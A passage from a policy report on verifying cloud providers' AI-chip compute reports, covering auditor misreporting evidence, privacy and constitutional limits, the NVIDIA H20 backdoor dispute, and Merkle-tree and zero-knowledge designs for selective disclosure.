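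Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new rules. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

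If, as in Gujarat, 59% of plants break the limit and auditors report only 7% of all plants as violators, a violator has at most a 12% chance of being reported by its auditor. In the deterrence model, the provider with a 30% margin would be deterred only if that chance were at least 15%. If its auditors underreported as much as Gujarat's, it would still have a reason to lie, even if every report led to the maximum fine.

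For compute, the experiment supports using verifiers assigned by the regulator and paid from a common fund. The evidence is unusually good because the assignment was random and the researchers could compare the reports with real measurements. But they introduced the changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown. Gujarat also had many auditors to choose from. If only three companies can verify AI chips, a provider will work with each of them regularly, and random assignment will give less protection against a friendly relationship.

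### A bank that didn't look

A duty to report suspicious customers can fail badly inside a large, closely supervised company. TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, among other charges, and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

According to US prosecutors, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, outside its automatic monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. Executives had held down the compliance budget while the bank grew. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One of them gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, and hundreds of the bank's reports on large cash deposits didn't name the man making them. In another case, employees opened accounts for the launderers and issued dozens of cash cards.

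The bank had two of the failures in the table. Its management didn't pay for systems that would have revealed the problem, and a few employees actively helped customers. Neither failure required the bank as a whole to decide to lie to the government. A cloud company could fail in the same way if it gave its customer checks to an understaffed team and paid its sales staff by commission.

### Do hyperscalers have too much to lose?

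The deterrence model partly supports the earlier argument that a false report for one customer isn't worth the risk to a large cloud company. Suppose a false report about the 1,500 H100s would cost a hyperscaler $5 billion in lost contracts and market value, on top of the fine. Lying to earn $7.9 million would then pay only if the chance of getting caught was below about one in 640. Even quite poor audits should have a better chance than that of catching the false report.

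But this argument treats the company as a single person who weighs all the consequences. The employee who makes the false entry may earn a commission from the contract and risk only their job. Super Micro was also a large public company with a great deal to lose, and prosecutors allege that its co-founder thanked Shao for "bringing big business". The argument is weakest for a provider with a large stake in its customer, because it may gain billions.

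Supporters can add that the smuggling cases haven't implicated a hyperscaler. This gives a regulator only weak evidence that hyperscalers would report honestly, because they have hardly had any compute reports to falsify. The 2024 US proposal to make them report foreign customers' training runs never became a final rule.

On this evidence, it is reasonable to expect that hyperscalers would rarely falsify reports about ordinary customers. That expectation doesn't extend to a hyperscaler's reports about itself or a company it partly owns, or to reports from a neocloud with unclear owners and few other customers. A regulator could therefore accept a hyperscaler's records of unrelated customers with occasional checks, and require independent evidence in the other cases.

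### Audit data that would settle it

A regulator could measure misreporting directly by auditing a random sample of filings. The regulator would assign and pay the auditors, who would count the chips, trace the customers' owners and compare the results with the provider's report. The sample has to be random, because audits that follow tips will find a lot of cheating whatever the true rate is.

If 300 randomly chosen hyperscaler filings were all accurate, the true rate of false filings would probably be below 1%. To test for the conflict of interest that worries Heim and colleagues, the regulator could compare filings about developers the hyperscalers partly own with filings about unrelated customers. If 5% of the first group and 1% of the second were false, auditing about 280 filings from each group would reveal the difference four times out of five. But there are few hyperscalers, and 300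 filings from five companies are much less informative than 300 from separate companies, because one bad compliance department could produce most of the errors.

The filings themselves may show signs of misreporting. In Gujarat, false readings clustered just below the legal limit. If many providers reported customers with between 11 and 12 million TPP and hardly any with slightly more, some providers might be understating their customers' totals. Customers can also lawfully rent just under the threshold, so the auditors would have to count the chips at a sample of these sites to check whether the reports were accurate.

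Detecting wilful blindness takes a different kind of test, which researchers have already run on firms that set up shell companies. Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in 182 countries, posing as customers who wanted an anonymous company. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% didn't ask for any identity documents. A regulator could send similar test customers to cloud providers, some with a Chinese parent company hidden two layers up the ownership chain and others with nothing to hide. The share of providers that asked the right questions would directly measure how far their customer records could be trusted.

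## Who should be able to see the reports

Anyone who audits a compute report has to see who rents which chips, and many lawful customers would rather keep that private. A developer's rental records can show when it is training a new model and roughly how large the training run is. The route the reports take therefore also determines how much private business information is revealed, and to whom.

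### What each holder would learn

A regulator that challenged every chip once a day would have a current map of the country's AI hardware. Usage readings would reveal far more. One reading a minute from 10,000 chips comes to 14.4 million readings a day. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognized training from similar data. A government could set up such a feed to enforce a limit on chips and then use it to see which companies are currently training models.

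Under the provider route, the cloud company could keep the details to itself until it received a lawful request. The United States adopted a similar arrangement for phone records. The National Security Agency collected records of Americans' calls in bulk until Congress ended the practice in 2015. After that, the phone companies kept the records, and the agency needed a court's approval to request those linked to a specific search term. The companies still sent the agency some records it had no authority to receive, and in 2018 it began deleting three years of records as a result.

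Sharing reports with the regulator only on request works best when it already suspects a particular customer. It would not help much with a customer that split its chips between two honest providers, because nobody would think to request the reports.

A provider may also compete with its customers, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do when they develop AI models and rent chips to rival developers. They already know how many chip-hours a rival uses because they bill for them, but they would learn more if a rule required customers to explain the purpose of each job. In a similar case in retail, the European Commission accused Amazon of using sellers' private data to help its own retail business, and in December 2022 the Commission accepted Amazon's commitment not to do so. Cloud customers could encrypt sensitive answers with an independent verifier's public key, so that the provider could forward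 them but not read them.

Neither holder is clearly more secure. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email, including that of the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS.

### Searches and compelled speech

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines how the US Constitution might limit compute reporting. Customers could invoke the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and providers could invoke the First Amendment, which also protects a right not to speak.

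A Fourth Amendment claim requires a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the numbers a person dials, but not to the conversation. By analogy, Lu expects courts to protect encrypted training data and models, but not compute purchases and usage logs.

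Technical limits on a provider's access support the customer's claim to Fourth Amendment protection. Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep their own encryption keys, and all three large providers offer confidential computing. Lu compares encryption to locking a briefcase, which courts have treated as a sign that the owner expects privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected. Lu answers that the Supreme Court's later decisions on cell phones give more weight to the amount and sensitivity of digital data. But those cases involved individuals' phones, and the courts have not settled the question for cloud data.

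The effect of contract terms is less predictable. One federal court held that a Microsoft user had consented to a scan of his files when he accepted the terms of service. A federal appeals court held that customers could expect privacy in their email even though their internet provider's terms let it access their messages. According to Lu, none of the three cloud companies' terms says explicitly that the company will monitor customers' content for law enforcement.

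Under the First Amendment, the government may require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information, as long as the burden isn't excessive. A requirement to report that a customer used 1,000 chips for 30 days would probably meet that standard. Courts might be stricter about a requirement to report whether the customer's model could help with cyberattacks, because that calls for a judgment.

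Lu also argues that ordering a provider to write decryption software would be compelled speech, because code can express ideas and the order would force the provider to contradict its own privacy promises. This is the weakest part of her case. The appeals court that famously treated code as speech later withdrew its decision, and many courts distinguish expressive code from code that only performs a function. Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI over a locked iPhone could have tested the argument, but the FBI got into the phone another way.

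### Does it help to go through a company?

The government can't avoid the Fourth Amendment by telling a company to do the searching. A company may search its own systems for business reasons and report what it finds. But if it searches mainly to help the government, courts can treat it as the government's agent.

Lu draws on cases about child sexual abuse material. US law makes online platforms report such material when they find it but doesn't make them look for it, so several appeals courts have treated their voluntary scans as private searches. Courts would probably treat cloud providers the same way if a rule made them report training runs they already knew about, but probably not if it made them inspect customers' data, because the large providers don't appear to do this for their own purposes.

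Federal appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open material that software has flagged but no employee has viewed. Two have held that they do, and two have held that they don't. If a provider's classifier flagged a hidden training run, whether officials needed a warrant to open the customer's files could therefore depend on which court heard the case.

On the direct route, the government itself makes the request, so the main question is what it asks for. A chip's model, identifier and firmware version resemble the usage data that Lu thinks is unprotected, while the snapshots of model weights in Shavit's scheme are much closer to content. Detailed power readings are harder to classify. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city was searching homes when it recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes, because the data revealed what happened inside. The court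 found the searches reasonable, partly because the city wasn't looking for crimes. A data center gets less protection than a home, but a compute regulator would be looking for violations.

The provider has rights over its own records too. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because it gave them no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing, are exceptions, and AI computing might become one. A provider that holds the records can object to a specific request before officials see anything. With a continuous feed, it would have to object before the feed began. The choice between these arrangements therefore affects who can object and when, more than what the government may lawfully collect.

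Lu recommends that governments ask only for objective usage and transaction data, and that chips report only what a rule requires. She accepts that this would be less useful to regulators. Her speech argument could also make the chip-based option harder, because a chipmaker ordered to write the firmware could object on the same grounds as a cloud provider.

Many of the customers the remote-access rule targets couldn't use these arguments. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment didn't cover a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico, and in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

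### The H20 episode

Foreign governments can object in other ways. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. The White House's AI Action Plan, published a week earlier, also recommended exploring location checks.

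The summons itself imposed no penalty, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much greater threat. China's 2023 review of the US memory maker Micron took seven weeks and forced some operators of critical infrastructure to stop using its chips. By August 12, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using H20s, particularly for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

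This doesn't show how much ordinary customers fear tracking, because China also wants its own chipmakers to succeed, and American officials had just publicly called the H20 outdated. But a proposal in Congress was enough to give a foreign regulator grounds to act, even though the H20 didn't send reports to Washington and no US law required it to.

NVIDIA denied the accusation the same day and published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in August. The reply compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government design that encrypted phone calls but gave officials a way to decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. The best-known one, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while disabling the government's access.

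The Clipper comparison is a good argument against Representative Foster's plan for chips that need a licence to connect, but a weaker one against attestation, because signing a nonce doesn't let anyone read a customer's data or turn the chip off. NVIDIA itself accepts monitoring software, arguing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

That distinction became harder to maintain in November 2026, when NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Operators can read the agent's source code, so it isn't a secret backdoor, but they can no longer refuse it without risking their relationship with NVIDIA. Their customers also have reason to ask questions. On the day of the announcement, *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) explained to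 German readers what tenants should clarify about the data the agent collects.

Foreign buyers cannot easily check a denial, because NVIDIA has published only an outline of how attestation works on its chips. Letting laboratories chosen by the buyers' governments inspect the firmware would be more convincing.

### A provider under two laws

A provider abroad may have to disobey one government to obey another. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if the transfer would conflict with European law. A separate EU privacy law restricts transfers of personal data, such as the names and email addresses of a customer's staff.

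If BIS asks a data center in Frankfurt for its full customer file, the company could break European law by complying or lose access to American chips by refusing. This conflict is mostly about records that only the provider has. A signed chip report is less likely to cause it, since the report contains a hardware identifier and firmware versions but no customer's name.

An American provider doesn't necessarily protect a foreign customer from this. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid order can obtain data that a US company controls, even if it stores the data abroad.

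A local authority could reduce the conflict by holding the customer records and telling BIS only about failed checks. Malaysia, for example, already has an agency that deals with advanced American AI chips, because it has required a permit to export or transship them since July 2025. But BIS would have to trust the local authority, which might prefer not to investigate a major local employer.

### One hash for 1,500 records

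Selective disclosure protects privacy when the provider can hold back details without choosing which ones the regulator will check. The provider can arrange this by committing to every record before it learns which records it must show. For a provider with 1,500 H100s, it would work like this:

1. The provider writes one record per chip, with its identifier, who rented it and when, and the customer's ultimate owner. It also enters a number, which is 15,832 (the chip's TPP) if the owner is Chinese and zero otherwise.
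2. It adds a long random number to each record and hashes the two together. Without the random number, an official could hash guesses about the customer until one matched.
3. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, together with the sum of the two TPP numbers. It repeats this until only one hash remains, which takes 11 rounds.
4. It sends the regulator the final hash, called the root, and the total TPP.
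5. The regulator picks some chips from its registry. The provider opens their records by sending each one with its random number and the 11 neighboring hashes and sums, which the regulator uses to recompute the root.

Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. Its root is 32 bytes long, and changing any record would change it. Opening one record takes less than half a kilobyte of supporting data and doesn't reveal other customers' names.

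Suppose the provider reports 500 chips rented to a Chinese-owned customer, or 7,916,000 TPP. The customer also rents 800 chips through a Dutch front company, and the provider has entered those chips as zero. The true total is 20,581,600 TPP, well over the threshold. Opening five records at random would almost certainly reveal at least one of the Dutch company's and leave the remaining 1,495 closed. The regulator can then investigate who owns that company, and the provider can't switch to a safer name because the root already fixes the old one.

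If the opened records match the root, the provider must have fixed them before it knew which ones the regulator would pick, but they could still be false. The Dutch company's record would match the root, and the regulator would discover the lie only by tracing the company's ownership. The root also doesn't show that the provider included every chip, so the regulator still needs an outside registry. If the regulator asks for the record of a chip that is on the registry but not in the tree, the provider will have nothing to open.

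The provider could also enter a negative number in one record to reduce the total. The regulator might not notice unless it opened that record.

Customers could help by checking their own records against the root. Bitcoin exchanges have used similar trees to let customers confirm that the exchange counted their balances. That works because customers want the exchange to count their money. A compute customer trying to stay under a threshold would benefit from a missing record, so it wouldn't complain about one.

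### Proving a total without revealing it

Even the total can be sensitive. If a provider has only one Chinese-owned customer, the total for Chinese-owned customers is that customer's total. A zero-knowledge proof would let the provider show that the total is below the threshold without revealing the number.

One method replaces the hash of each TPP number with a commitment that allows addition. To commit to a number *v*, the provider picks a random number *r* and computes:

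C = g^v × h^r

Here g and h are fixed public values in a mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows how to express one as a power of the other. The random number hides *v*, and the provider can't later claim a different *v*. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers:

C₁ × C₂ = g^(v₁ + v₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)

The regulator multiplies all 1,500 commitments to get a commitment to the total, *T*, without learning *T* itself. The provider then supplies a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies within set limits. Here it shows that 12,000,000 − *T* isn't negative, which means the total is no higher than the threshold of 12,000,000. Range proofs for the individual records would also rule out negative entries.

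This part of the cryptography is mature. *Bulletproofs*, which Benedikt Bünz and colleagues published in 2018, describes a method for proving that a hidden 64-bit number is within a given range, using about 670 bytes. A combined proof for 2,048 chips would need about 1.4 kilobytes. The cryptocurrency Monero has used the method since 2018. In 2015, researchers designed a related system, Provisions, which lets a Bitcoin exchange prove that it can cover its debts without revealing its customers or its totals. They found it practical for millions of customers.

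The provider would also have to prove that the hidden records refer to genuine chips. Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat showed in 2024 that a computer could prove in about 60 milliseconds that it held a valid signature of a common type, without revealing the signature. At that speed, proving one signature from each of 1,500 chips would take 90 seconds, although checking each chip's certificates would add several times more work.

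Proving what a job did is much harder than proving totals. In 2024, a system called Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image model with 10 million parameters. A large language model can have tens of thousands of times as many parameters and take hundreds of thousands of steps to train. A regulator could try out proofs of totals now, but proving an entire large training run would require methods far faster than Kaizen's.

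A zero-knowledge proof also doesn't show that the records are accurate. If the provider commits to a false figure of zero for the Dutch company's chips, it can still produce a valid proof that the total is below the threshold. The proof can therefore replace the published total, but the regulator would still need to open some records in the random checks.

### What to collect and when to delete it

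The two sides could settle much of this dispute by agreeing on the exact data fields, since a list of chip identifiers is far less intrusive than a feed of power readings. One possible division is:

| Information | When the regulator sees it |
|---|---|
| Chip identifiers, models and signed replies | Every month |
| Proof that totals are below the threshold | Every month |
| A chip's customer and the customer's owner | When the regulator picks that chip |
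| Detailed power and usage readings | After a specific request that the provider can challenge |
| Customer's code, data and model weights | With a warrant |

Morrison Foerster notes that BIS will accept comments on the remote-access rule until January 19, 2027. Companies that object to broad reporting could use that time to propose the fields they would accept.

Retention limits require a harder compromise, because investigators may need old records that customers want deleted. With a commitment scheme, the provider could keep the records for the five years that export rules generally require, while the regulator kept only the roots. Five years of monthly roots would fit in less than two kilobytes. The regulator could delete opened records 90 days after finishing a check unless it had started an investigation. Providers could delete detailed power readings after 30 days, since the readings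 reveal more about customers and the threshold doesn't depend on them.

The scheme would need testing for leaks as well as for cheating. A provider with 20 consenting customers could give outside analysts six months of filings and ask which customer began a large training run. An analyst who guessed at random would be right 5% of the time. If the analysts did much better, the monthly filings would reveal too much. During the same test, the provider could enter false owners in some records and measure how many the random openings and ownership checks caught.
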